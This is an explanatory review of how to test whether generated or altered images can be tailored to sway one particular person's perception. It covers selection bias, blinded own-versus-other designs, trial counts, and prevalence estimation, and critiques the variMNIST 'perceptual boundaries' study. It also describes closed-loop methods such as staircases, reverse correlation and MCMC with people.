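A search for images that work on Anna has to try many candidates and keep the best. Suppose that an experimenter makes 200 altered photographs, none of which has any effect, and shows each one ten times in a two-way choice. Anna guesses every time. The chance that a given image draws nine or ten target answers is

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}}=\frac{11}{1024}\approx 1.07\%$$

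and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{11}{1024}\right)^{200}\approx 88\%$$

The experimenter will therefore usually end up with an image that got the target answer nine times in ten. On new trials it will get that answer about five times in ten, because that was its true rate all along.

Selection also exaggerates images that do have an effect. Let the images' true rates vary around an average $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single answer around the image's own rate, and let $n$ be the number of showings. The best estimate of the true rate $r$ of an image with an observed rate $r_{\text{obs}}$ is

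$$\hat r=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,(r_{\text{obs}}-\mu)$$

If the images' true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, an image that scored nine out of ten has an expected true rate of only about 54%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the expected rate is about 76%. A high score is stronger evidence of a high true rate when the images' rates differ more, but the experimenter should still expect a lower score when the image is retested.

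The remedy is a held-out test, in which the experimenter picks an image, stops changing it, and counts only answers from new trials. An image with no effect would draw 27 or more target answers in 40 such trials about 2% of the time. That figure assumes only one image is tested. Testing the top five and reporting the best would make a false positive more likely. If the claim is about the method rather than one image, the test should also use new photographs. Wichmann and Geirhos similarly argue that predicting new data is a stricter test of vision models than fitting data already collected.

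Choosing participants by their results can mislead in the same way. If all 389 participants in one of the experiments with nearly identical pairs had been guessing, about 12 would still have scored 17 or more out of 24 at any given pixel budget. Presenting those 12 as unusually susceptible would mistake luck for susceptibility. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", and counts removing outliers after seeing the results as another form of it. Small studies can also mislead, because they tend to detect a true effect only when chance has made it look considerably larger than it is, as *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains.

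Adding more raters can't show that a method of making images works if they judge only a few images. In reverse correlation, participants repeatedly choose between versions of a face covered in different random patterns, and researchers average the chosen patterns into a picture of what each group had in mind. Other people then rate the pictures. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* acknowledges a known flaw in this procedure. The ratings can differ significantly even when the pictures differ only at random, because hundreds of raters will notice if chance makes one face look slightly friendlier. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* limits the problem by having raters judge 527 separate pictures, one from each participant in the first stage. The same problem arises when an experimenter makes one image for a particular observer and one for somebody else, however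 many answers are collected about those two images.

### What the participant knows

Forced choice can hide what the participant saw. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports, for example, that in Zhou and Firestone's experiments with 48 labels, the label the network chose ranked only ninth or tenth in popularity on average. For at least three quarters of the images, another label was more popular.

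Free naming avoids this by having participants type what they see before any list appears. The test is demanding because participants shown a clear dog with a faint crab added will answer "dog". Whoever judges whether "lobster" counts as "crab" must not have seen the options and shouldn't know which image the answer belongs to.

A participant may also work out the purpose of the experiment and try to help. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the purpose demand characteristics. They are a particular risk when the participant has already spent hours supplying answers for a search. If Anna has answered 3,000 questions about crabs, she can guess that the next one will be about crabs even if the image doesn't look like a crab to her.

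Blinding deals with part of this problem. A computer picks the order of the images, and neither Anna nor the experimenter knows which ones the search made for her. At the end, the experimenter can ask Anna to pick out the ones made for her. If she does better than chance, her answers in the main test may come from recognising them.

A sham search tests whether Anna's answers contributed to the effect. The experimenter repeats the whole procedure with her answers shuffled, so that each is attached to the wrong image. The sham search uses the same number of steps and the same pixel budget, and it produces images with similar graininess and edges, but these images contain no information about which images swayed her. If they work as well as the real ones, the success came from the procedure or the guide model, not from her answers.

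Catch trials, which have an obvious right answer, show whether the participant is paying attention. In the second stage of the 527-picture study, the researchers excluded 108 of 688 raters for failing an attention check and another seven for giving nearly every image the same rating. Researchers should set such rules before looking at the results, or the exclusions become another form of selection.

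Long experiments also change the participant. Looking at one kind of image for a while can make the next image look less like it. People also learn which details matter, and they get tired. Mixing the conditions in random order spreads these changes evenly across them. Random order doesn't stop Anna from remembering an image, so it is better to show her many different images once each. This tests whether the method can keep producing images that fool her.

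### Images made for someone else

Even if Anna passes every test so far, the images made for her may work equally well on anyone. The own-versus-other comparison tests this by also showing Anna images made for other people, and showing those people the images made for her.

Showing both sets to Anna alone is not enough. Take a second participant, Ben, and these invented rates of target answers:

| Participant | Images made for Anna | Images made for Ben |
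|---|---|---|
| Anna, without tailoring | 70% | 60% |
| Ben, without tailoring | 60% | 50% |
| Anna, with tailoring | 70% | 55% |
| Ben, with tailoring | 55% | 60% |

Without tailoring, Anna's images still beat Ben's by 10 points, whether she or Ben is looking at them, so her images are stronger for both of them. That could easily happen if Anna answered more consistently during the search and gave it better information.

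Let $r_{AB}$ be Anna's rate of target answers to the images made for Ben, and name the other rates in the same way. The advantage of tailoring is

$$T=\frac{(r_{AA}-r_{AB})+(r_{BB}-r_{BA})}{2}$$

Anna's general readiness to give target answers cancels inside the first pair of brackets, and Ben's cancels inside the second. If one set of images is stronger for everyone, the difference raises one bracketed term and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels too, leaving only the interaction between person and image. $T$ is zero without tailoring and 10 points with it.

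The comparison is therefore the decisive test of tailoring, and it also guards against several other errors. A wish to please the experimenter, a liking for the word "crab" and poor concentration on the day all affect both sets of images about equally, provided that the participant can't tell the sets apart. Familiarity affects the sets differently, because Anna saw the candidates from her own search and not those from Ben's. The test images should therefore start from photographs that neither of them has seen.

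A third set of images, made from everyone's pooled answers, shows whether tailoring helps. Images made for Anna could work better on her than images made for Ben, but worse than images made for the average person. That would be likely if the search had only a few hundred noisy answers from Anna and many thousands from the group.

### Few people, many trials

A claim about one person depends mainly on how much data that person provides, although psychologists often prefer large samples. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) argue for treating each participant as a separate replication of the experiment. They note that Hermann Ebbinghaus established his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that vision researchers often publish results from two or three practised observers. Normand (2016) also argues for studying individuals intensively in *Less Is More*.

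Smith and Little illustrate the argument with a simulation of response times. Each simulated participant completed 400 trials in each of four conditions, and only some participants showed the effect being tested. Tests on individuals detected the effect more than 90% of the time when it was present. With four participants, a test on the group average did about as well only if all four showed the effect. If any of them lacked it, the group test detected it about 30% of the time. The number of trials was customary rather than calculated, so it isn't a target for other experiments.

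The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. The table assumes a two-way choice, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. The last two columns are for comparing Anna's own images with other people's, assuming that other people's images draw the target answer 50% of the time.

| True rate for Anna's images | Trials to tell it from 50% | Trials to tell own from other | Time at two seconds a trial |
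|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,900 | about 15,500 | 8.6 hours |
| 55% | about 620 | about 2,500 | 1.4 hours |
| 60% | about 150 | about 610 | 20 minutes |
| 70% | about 37 | about 150 | 5 minutes |

The own-versus-other comparison needs four times as many trials because both rates are uncertain and each set gets half of the trials. An effect of 2 points, like the group average at the smallest budget in the experiments with nearly identical pairs, is barely practical to test on one person. An effect of 10 points can be tested in a single short session. Some participants will do far more trials than that requires. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* lists studies with between 390 and 20,000 trials, and notes that only the most committed people will put up with the larger numbers.

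The calculation assumes a different image on every trial. If the images' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with ten images leaves an uncertainty of about 3 points in the method's average success, however many times Anna sees each one. The dataset behind *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* instead has 123,000 answers from 246 people to 19,952 images. That is 500 answers per person but only about six per image, so any test on an individual has to pool that person's answers over many images.

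Smith and Little accept that their approach suits some questions badly, including those where testing changes the effect. Whether someone can be fooled may well be such a question, if the trick stops working once the person knows about it. More trials on the same person can't fix that, so the experimenter would have to test many people once each, and could then say very little about any one of them.

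### How common is the effect?

Once the experimenter has tested several people separately, the number who pass gives an estimate for the population. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, start from the fact that some people pass by luck. If a share $\gamma$ of the population would truly pass and the false positive rate is $\alpha$, a randomly chosen person passes with probability $\gamma+(1-\gamma)\alpha$. If $k$ out of $n$ people pass, the most probable value of $\gamma$ is

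$$\hat\gamma=\frac{k/n-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

When 24 of 30 people pass at a false positive rate of 5%, $\gamma$ is estimated at 79% and lies between 61% and 91% with 96% probability. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method works with any individual-level test that controls its false positive rate.

This approach can find effects that cancel out in an average. Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people from a population in which effects ran in both directions and averaged zero. With 500 trials each, 32 of the 50 passed an individual test, giving an estimated prevalence of 62%, although the group average was not significantly different from zero. An altered photograph that pushed some viewers towards "crab" and others away from it would produce the same pattern, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the alteration had failed.

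Even a few people can provide strong evidence that an effect exists in somebody. If nobody had the effect, three or more out of five would pass about 1.2 times in 1,000. (Ince and colleagues give this figure for two out of five, but the binomial formula gives 2.3% for that.)

The estimated prevalence is the share of people who would pass this test, which can be far below the share who have the effect. Suppose everyone follows the perturbation on 55% of trials. With 100 trials each, only about a quarter would pass, and the estimated prevalence would be about 20%. With 620 trials each, the same people would give an estimate of about 79%. In their simulations, Ince and colleagues found that the number of trials per person affected the estimate much more than the number of people did. A low estimate from a short experiment therefore isn't evidence that few people are susceptible.

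### A protocol for one person

The following design would detect a 10-point advantage for Anna's own images nearly 90% of the time in each round of testing. It uses ten participants, so nine people besides Anna can supply comparison images and look at hers.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before collecting any data, the experimenters publish the pixel budget, the viewing time, the number of trials, the exclusion rules and the result that will count as success. The viewing time is at least 200 milliseconds, with no mask.
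2. **Collect the answers.** All ten people go through the same search, or answer the same questions for a personalised model. The experimenters then stop changing the models.
3. **Make four sets of images for Anna.** They use her own answers, the other nine people's answers taken separately, everyone's answers pooled, and her answers shuffled. Every image starts from a new photograph of a dog. Half of each set aims at "crab" and half at "frog", so that a preference for one word gains nothing.
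4. **Test her blind.** Anna sees 500 images from each set, once each, in random order over several days. After 400 of them she chooses between "crab" and "frog". After the other 100 she types what she saw. She finds out which task it is only when the image has gone. Another 200 catch trials show clear photographs of crabs and frogs.
5. **Test the other nine in the same way.** The images made for Anna are among those that they see. If hers are simply stronger, the others will give more target answers to them than to images made for anyone else but themselves.
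6. **Repeat it.** Two weeks later, Anna takes the test again with images made from new photographs by the same models.

To pass, Anna has to give target answers to her own images at least 6 points more often than to the other people's images and to the sham images, in both rounds. A method that doesn't work would pass the comparison with other people's images in both rounds about once in 400 attempts. The experimenters can claim that the images are tailored to Anna only if the other nine people don't show the same preference for them. To claim that tailoring is worth the effort, they also need Anna to give target answers to her own images more often than to the pooled ones.

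The typed answers show what kind of effect it is. If Anna passes but types "dog" every time, the images sway her choices without changing what she recognises. If she also types the target, "crab" or "frog", and does so more often for her own images, they have changed what she recognises.

The same data give a rough estimate of how common the effect is. If six of the ten pass a single round, the estimate is 58%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to more than 80%.

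## Can an image be made that two particular people see differently?

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Chen Wei, Chi Zhang and colleagues made images of digits meant to lead one chosen person to answer "3" and another to answer "7". It is the most direct test so far of tailoring images to particular people using only their behaviour. Networks tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to everyone's. When the researchers made new images with these personal networks, pairs of people split in the intended direction more often than before. But both people probably answered as intended on no more than a third of the images, and perhaps on far fewer.

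### Drawing a digit that two classifiers disagree about

The images come from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. This one starts with pure noise and removes it in 50 small steps to produce a picture. Wei and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Without added guidance, it generates ordinary digits.

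To steer it, they used classifier guidance. At each step, the procedure computes a loss from one or more classifiers and moves the half-finished image a little in the direction that lowers this loss:

$$x_{t-1}=D(x_t)-\gamma\,\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps to go, $D$ is the diffusion model's cleaning step, and $\gamma$ sets how hard the classifiers push. To get an image that classifier $A$ calls a 3 and classifier $B$ calls a 7, the loss is

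$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p_A(3\mid x)-\log p_B(7\mid x)$$

The aim is the same as for Golan and colleagues' controversial stimuli, but here the cleaning steps repeatedly make the image more like handwriting. Without those steps, the images were so noisy that people classified them almost at random.

Half of the 20,000 images were made with this loss, using every pairing of five classifiers. The other half were made with a single classifier and a loss that favoured equal probability for two digits. To weed out scribbles, the researchers asked a separate group of people whether each image was a digit at all, and trained a network on the answers of the 276 who passed an attention check. They then used this network to guide and filter the images for the main experiment.

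None of these images has a pixel budget, because there is usually no original to measure the change from. Wei and colleagues tried penalising changes from an existing MNIST digit, but a penalty discourages large changes without setting a limit on them.

### Which digits divided people?

The researchers recruited 400 people online to name the digit in 500 images each, choosing from all ten digits with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who did badly on ten ordinary digits mixed in as catch trials. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 usable answers to 19,943 images, which make up the variMNIST dataset.

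On close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits. How often people split between the two depended heavily on the pair. More than 35% of the images aimed at 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 divided people, compared with under 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8.

The standard for counting an image as dividing people was lenient, though. The less popular of the two digits needed only 10% of the answers, and each image had about six answers, so one person giving a different answer was enough. That person might have pressed the wrong key, and participants could miss three of the ten ordinary digits and stay in the dataset.

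### Tuning a classifier to one person's answers

Tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new examples. Wei and colleagues first tuned each classifier on answers from all 246 people, mixed with an equal share of ordinary MNIST digits so that it would still recognise clear handwriting. They then made a copy for each person and tuned it further, with that person's answers making up half of the mix. They kept back a fifth of the answers for testing, leaving roughly 380 per person for training and 95 for testing.

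The group stage raised prediction accuracy on the ambiguous digits by about 20 percentage points. The individual stage added about 5 more, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. Almost all of the gain from the individual stage came from images that people read differently, as expected, since a digit that everyone reads the same way reveals little about any one person.

An October 2024 version of *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, based on a smaller set of 4,741 images, reports the accuracies. The original classifiers predicted 28% of answers, the group-tuned ones 56%, and the individually tuned ones 62%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from tuning to the group, and a network tuned to Anna would still be wrong about more than a third of her answers. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because a person may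 not always give the same answer to the same image. Nobody named the same image twice, so the highest accuracy a network could reach for one person is unknown.

The description of the test data casts some doubt on the 5-point improvement. Wei and colleagues write that they chose each person's test answers so as not to overlap with the group's test answers. Read literally, this would mean that the group network had already trained on each person's test answers. The wording may just be a mistake, and the code and data for *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* are public, so anyone can check. It is also reassuring that prediction again improved consistently when the researchers later tuned the group networks to 18 new people, whose answers could not have been in the group data.

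They also used each person's network to predict everybody else's answers, and sorted people into eight clusters in which each person's network predicted the other members' answers well. They report that a network predicts people in its own cluster better than people outside it, which was bound to happen because they formed the clusters from the same predictions. If the clusters appear in new data too, an image tailored to Anna should also work on everyone else in her cluster.

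### Setting one person's network against another's

For the manipulation test, the 18 new participants came to the laboratory in six groups of three. Each group contains three possible pairs, which makes 18 pairs in all. The experiment had two rounds:

1. Each person named the digit in about 500 images from variMNIST, and the researchers tuned a network to the answers.
2. For each pair, they guided the diffusion model with the two personal networks in place of classifiers $A$ and $B$. This gave about 180 new images per pair, each with one digit prescribed for one person and another for the partner. Everyone saw the images made for both of their pairs, about 360 in total.

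Suppose an image is meant to look like a "3" to Anna and a "7" to Ben. Wei and colleagues count it as a success if one of them answers "3" and the other "7", even if Anna is the one who answers "7". Their "targeted ratio" is the share of successes in which both people give the intended answers. If both answer "3" or both answer "7", the image counts as biased. If either gives any other digit, it counts as a failure.

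Compared with the first-round images, successes rose by about 3% and the targeted ratio rose by about 12%, and both gains were statistically significant ($p<0.001$). Biased outcomes rose by 1% and failures fell by 4%. The targeted ratio rose in nearly all of the 18 pairs, and the success rate rose in most of them.

### How often did both people answer as intended?

Neither the paper's text nor its project page, *BAM framework demo*, states in words the rates behind these gains. Every image is a success, a bias or a failure, so the three shares add up to 100%, and any changes in percentage points must add up to zero. The changes of +3, +1 and −4 do, which fits percentage points. The 12% is probably in percentage points too.

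Nobody made the first-round images with those two people in mind, so the choice of which person was "supposed" to say "3" was arbitrary, and the targeted ratio should have been about 50%. Tailoring would then have raised it to about 62%.

The success rate for the first round can't be pinned down in the same way, but it has an upper limit. If a share $p$ of people read an image as a 3 and everyone else reads it as a 7, two people picked at random will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. Both people answer as intended when an image is a success and also goes the right way round, so the rate is the success rate multiplied by the targeted ratio:

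| First-round success rate (assumed) | Both as intended, first round | Both as intended, tailored images | The wrong way round, tailored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 27% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 20% |

Even in the last row, both people gave the intended answers on only a third of the images, compared with the quarter expected if each had chosen between "3" and "7" by tossing a coin.

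This is why the gains mislead when they are quoted alone. The targeted ratio leaves out every image on which the two people agreed or named another digit, so a 12% rise in it doesn't mean that the researchers controlled both people's answers on 12% more of the images. In the second row, the share of images that worked as intended rises by 4 points. Calling that a 43% improvement is equally accurate but sounds far more impressive. The abstract describes a "reliable method" for manipulating pairs of people, but no row in the table justifies that description.

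The same numbers also show how far apart the images pushed the two people. Say Anna answers "3" with probability $a$ and Ben with probability $b$, and both otherwise answer "7". If their answers are independent, the rate of intended splits minus the rate of reversed ones is

$$a(1-b)-(1-a)b=a-b$$

The gap between the last two columns is therefore roughly how much Anna and Ben differ in their readiness to say "3" to an image designed to make them disagree. It ranges from about 3 points in the top row to about 13 in the bottom one. That is larger than the 2 points by which the smallest perturbations swayed the average viewer in the experiments with nearly identical pairs, but the images here could already be read either way.

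Such a difference is easy to detect across 3,240 images but hard to detect in one pair's 180. In the 20% row, a pair would produce about 41 successes, about 25 of them in the intended direction. Chance alone would give about 20 in that direction, and a pair would need 27 to pass a test at the 5% level. So the study is good evidence that tailoring works on average across pairs, but a typical pair's results couldn't show that it had worked on them.

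### More ambiguous images, or better-aimed ones?

Wei and colleagues compared the tailored images only with first-round images, which were guided by classifiers that had never been tuned to human answers. The networks behind the tailored images had been tuned first to how people in general read ambiguous digits, and then to how one person does. The group tuning had improved prediction four times as much as the individual tuning, and a network that better predicts where people's readings differ will make images that more people read differently, whoever they are. The group tuning could therefore easily account for the 3-point rise in successes.

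Knowledge of people in general can't explain the 12-point rise in the targeted ratio. Anna and Ben look at the same image, and a group network predicts the same answer for both, so it can't identify which of them will say "3". Making an image more ambiguous doesn't help with that either. The rise is therefore the real evidence for tailoring in this study, and should have come first in any summary of it.

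The paper describes no test in which people saw images made for a pair they didn't belong to. The groups of three would have made this easy. Anna saw the images made for her and Ben and those made for her and the third member, Carl, but not those made for Ben and Carl. Another 180 trials per person would have covered the missing pair and allowed a comparison between images made for a person's own pairs and images made for the other pair. Showing one group's images to another group would have been more useful. If two strangers disagree about Anna and Ben's images as often as Anna and Ben do, then the higher success rate doesn't depend on the images being made for Anna and Ben. Images made with two copies of the group network would test the same thing.

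### Seeing a seven, or preferring to answer "7"

Suppose that whenever they can't decide, Anna tends to press "7" and Ben tends to press "3". Their networks will learn these habits from 500 answers each. The search can then produce a smudge halfway between the two digits. Anna will press "7" and Ben will press "3", and this will count as a success in the intended direction even if the smudge looks the same to both of them.

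If equal numbers of images were aimed in each direction, these habits would cancel out, and a targeted ratio above 50% would have to come from something in the individual images. Wei and colleagues kept the samples "as balanced as possible", but they don't report results separately for the two directions. An imbalance seems likely because images that go against two people's habits are harder to find. The 2024 version of *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* mentions that some participants consistently disagreed about particular digits, such as 3 and 7 or 3 and 8. This could reflect a difference in either perception or habit.

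Forced choice adds to the difficulty because it can make one person's uncertainty look like a disagreement between two people. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, used a task that separates uncertainty from disagreement. They took synthetic digits that another team had made by blending two digits inside a generative network, and asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits in turn. About six people saw each image.

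| | Ordinary MNIST digits | Synthetic ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which viewers were not unanimous | 40% | 81% |
| Images whose most popular answer differed from the original label | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of viewers who were unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |

The last row shows that about four in ten viewers were unsure about a typical synthetic digit. If they had been made to choose, many might have given a different answer a minute later. These are not the variMNIST images, but they are of the same kind, so some of the splits between Anna and Ben are probably due to this kind of chance variation. It would affect both directions equally, pulling the targeted ratio towards 50% and hiding part of any lasting difference between them.

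The middle row helps explain why tuning to human answers helped so much. A classifier supplied the original labels for the synthetic digits, and it disagreed with the most common human answer on a third of them. Models and people both find such images hard, but they don't read them as the same digit.

Even a perfect score would not show that anyone had been fooled, because neither answer is wrong for an image drawn to lie between a 3 and a 7. The experiment tests whether a search can find an image that two people see differently because of tendencies they already have, as happened by accident with the dress. Finding such an image is much easier than making Anna see a 7 in a clear 3.

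### From digits to photographs and faces

Handwritten digits are simple images, with 784 grey values and ten categories that every participant knows. Wei and colleagues repeated the first two stages with photographs of the nine kinds of animal that Gaziv and colleagues had used. The guided search worked on CLIP's internal description of an image, which a diffusion model turned into a picture. The pairs that most often divided people were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. It was easier to make people disagree about animals than about digits, but tuning gained less, about 4 points for the group stage and about 2 for the individual one. The researchers tuned only a single added layer and left the rest of CLIP unchanged, which may have limited what the networks could learn. They report no manipulation test with animals, so the evidence that a search can make two particular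 people disagree about an image comes only from digits.

Members of the same laboratory then turned to faces. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, generated 1,678 faces with expressions between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. Participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and picked the emotion it showed. The task measures how people read an expression, not what they feel. Of 100 participants, 66 passed the attention check and supplied 22,450 answers. The researchers tuned three classifiers:

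| Classifier | Gain from group tuning | Further gain from individual tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| DAN | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| ResEmoNet | 35 points | 1 point |

The group gains differ so much because the classifiers started from different levels. The individual gains are all small, even though one might expect people to differ more over an ambiguous face than over a badly written digit. Deng and colleagues didn't make new faces for particular people either. No independent group appears to have repeated the digit manipulation, so the evidence for it still comes from 18 participants.

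Gains are also small when a network is tuned to a different kind of judgement. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tuned DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar two images look to people, to individual participants, then used it in a model that predicts brain responses to a stimulus. After tuning, 6.2% of image pairs newly matched the person's own judgements and 3.5% no longer did, a net gain of 2.7 percentage points. *NeuroVolve* (2025) also makes images for one person at a time, but optimises them for that person's brain responses rather than for their answer.

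One possible reason for the small individual gains is that the personal networks had little data to learn from. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so 500 answers spread evenly would amount to about 11 per pair, which is hardly enough to learn where a particular person draws the line between a 3 and a 7. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) instead tested each person on a single pair of categories, with the stated aim of capturing biases within single observers. In one condition, 20 people each made 300 choices between "duck" and "rabbit" for ambiguous images. In the other, another 20 chose between "elephant" and "rabbit". The experimenters excluded one person whose responses looked unrealistic. Such data would give a personal model far more information about one boundary, but none about any other.

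Wei and colleagues suggest a different remedy, choosing the images adaptively instead of at random. A network that already roughly predicts how Anna reads digits could select the image for which her answer would be most informative, update on that answer, and then select the next one.

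## Can a search be guided by one person's own responses?

Wei and colleagues searched for images using a network as a stand-in for each person. A closed-loop search uses the person's own responses instead, and each response determines the next image. The main difficulty is that each trial provides very little information.

### How much one answer can carry

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A two-way answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, a limit that Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Gibbs Sampling with People*. A nine-way answer carries at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. Over 500 trials, two-way answers can provide at most 500 bits, and nine-way answers at most about 1,600.

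Just deciding whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 values in a photograph takes one bit per value. At two seconds per two-way answer, Anna would need about 84 hours, even if every answer were perfectly informative. Each gradient computed by a guide model gives the direction for every value.

Real answers carry less, because people don't always answer the same way. Suppose that Anna gives the answer that fits the image with probability $q$, and the opposite answer otherwise. Each answer then carries at most

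$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. At $q=75\%$ this is 0.19 bits, so 500 answers carry about 94. At 55% it is 0.007 bits, and 500 answers carry fewer than 4, which is enough to single out one image from about a dozen candidates. A search that relies on barely visible effects will therefore get almost nowhere in a session.

The usual solution is to search a much smaller space. An image generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture, and similar codes give similar pictures. Several of the face generators in these experiments use codes of 512 numbers. Experimenters often reduce these to about ten with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the codes vary most. Even 94 bits is more than 9 bits for each of ten axes, enough in principle to distinguish hundreds of positions along each one. But the search can only find pictures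 that the generator can make, and those are usually entirely new, so no pixel budget applies.

### Searching along one axis

Adaptive threshold procedures are the simplest closed-loop searches, because they change only one number. Suppose a slider fades a crab into a photograph of a dog, and the experimenter wants the weakest blend that Anna will call a crab. One common version, called a staircase, weakens the blend by one step after two "crab" answers in a row and strengthens it by one step after any "dog" answer. If Anna says "crab" with probability $p$, she does so twice in a row with probability $p^2$. The staircase settles where moves in both directions are equally likely, so $p^2=1/2$ and $p$ is about 71%.

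A few dozen trials can give a usable estimate because most of them fall near the threshold, where Anna's answer is in doubt. Trials with an obvious answer would add almost no information. The same procedure could find the point at which a particular listener switches from "Laurel" to "Yanny". But a staircase only finds how far to go along an axis that the experimenter has to choose.

### Templates in pure noise

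Reverse correlation can find the axis along which changes to an image affect one person's answers. The experimenter shows the person many patterns of random noise and asks whether each contains, say, a letter S. Subtracting the average of the "no" patterns from the average of the "yes" patterns gives an estimate of the person's internal template, the arrangement of light and dark that makes them say "yes". Pixels that don't influence the answer have about the same average in both groups, so the difference mainly shows the pixels that do.

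This works even when no S is present. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people only white noise. The observers firmly believed they had seen the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another, and the researchers reconstructed the templates behind these reports. The method also works for individuals. A 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, described by cogsci.nl, recovered reasonably clear outlines of faces from the noise for single participants.

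Estimating a template takes many trials. Assume that the observer compares each pattern with a fixed template, says "yes" half the time, and has as much internal noise as there is variation in the patterns. With $T$ trials and $D$ image values, the correlation between the estimated and true templates is then about

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{s}{1+s}},\qquad s=\frac{T}{\pi D}$$

| Values in the image | Correlation after 500 trials | Correlation after 20,000 trials |
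|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 1,376 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 150,528 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The middle row is for patterns of 32 by 43 pixels, the size Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues used when they asked 16 observers to detect a face in white noise. For a full-size photograph, even 20,000 trials would give only a faint likeness of the template.

Experimenters can get around this by varying a generator's latent code instead of individual pixels. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* uses generated faces to show one participant's idea of, for example, a masculine face. The experimenter can average the codes of the faces the participant puts in one category, subtract the average for the opposite category, and search further along the resulting axis.

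### Letting a person steer a chain of images

In reverse correlation the experimenter can choose every pattern in advance. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, proposed a method in which the person's choices determine the sequence. It starts with an arbitrary image $x$ and repeats three steps:

1. The computer makes a random change to $x$, giving a candidate $x^*$.
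2. The participant chooses which of the two belongs to a category, such as cats.
3. The chosen image becomes the new $x$.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way for computers to draw samples from a complicated probability distribution, and here the person takes over the decision to accept or reject a candidate. Let $\pi(x)$ be how typical an image is of the participant's idea of a cat. If the participant picks each image in proportion to its typicality, the candidate wins with probability

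$$\frac{\pi(x^*)}{\pi(x)+\pi(x^*)}$$

Multiplying this by $\pi(x)$ gives an expression that stays the same when $x$ and $x^*$ are swapped. If the chain visits images in proportion to their typicality, moves from $x$ to $x^*$ are therefore as frequent as moves back, and the proportions don't change. In the long run, the images in the chain are a sample of what the participant would call a cat. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) applied the method to natural categories in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*. In one experiment, they estimated the animal shapes that people associate with giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. Dallinger's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* replicates this experiment as a software demonstration.

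People may not choose in exact proportion to typicality. Harrison and colleagues show that the method still works if people choose the image that seems better but judge each image with some noise. The chain then samples from $\pi(x)^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is larger for a less noisy judge. If one image is four times as typical as another, a person with $\gamma=1$ picks it 80% of the time, and a noisier judge with $\gamma=0.5$ picks it 67% of the time. When the judge is noisy, many of the images in the chain are poor examples.

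The size of the random changes is also a problem, because small changes make the chain slow to reach the good images and large ones make it hard to settle on the best. Harrison and colleagues therefore replaced the two-way choice with a slider. The participant moves it along one axis of the latent space until the picture looks most like, for example, a trustworthy face. The next trial starts from that picture and uses another axis. This is a human version of Gibbs sampling, which draws one coordinate at a time while holding the others fixed. If Anna can distinguish 50 positions on the slider, one setting can carry up to 5.6 bits.

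The researchers compared the methods by asking participants to find the colour that best matched a word such as "lavender" or "eggshell". New participants rated the slider method's colours as better matches, and the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for the extra time a slider takes. Averaging ten people's settings at each step improved the colours further.

For faces, the researchers used ten axes of StyleGAN, an image generator, and averaged five settings per step. One pass through the axes was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good examples of "serious", "fun" or "youthful". A pass takes 50 slider settings, which one person could make in under ten minutes at ten seconds each. But 293 people shared the work, so the faces show common stereotypes. They also reflect the generator's biases, including a prevalence of white faces.

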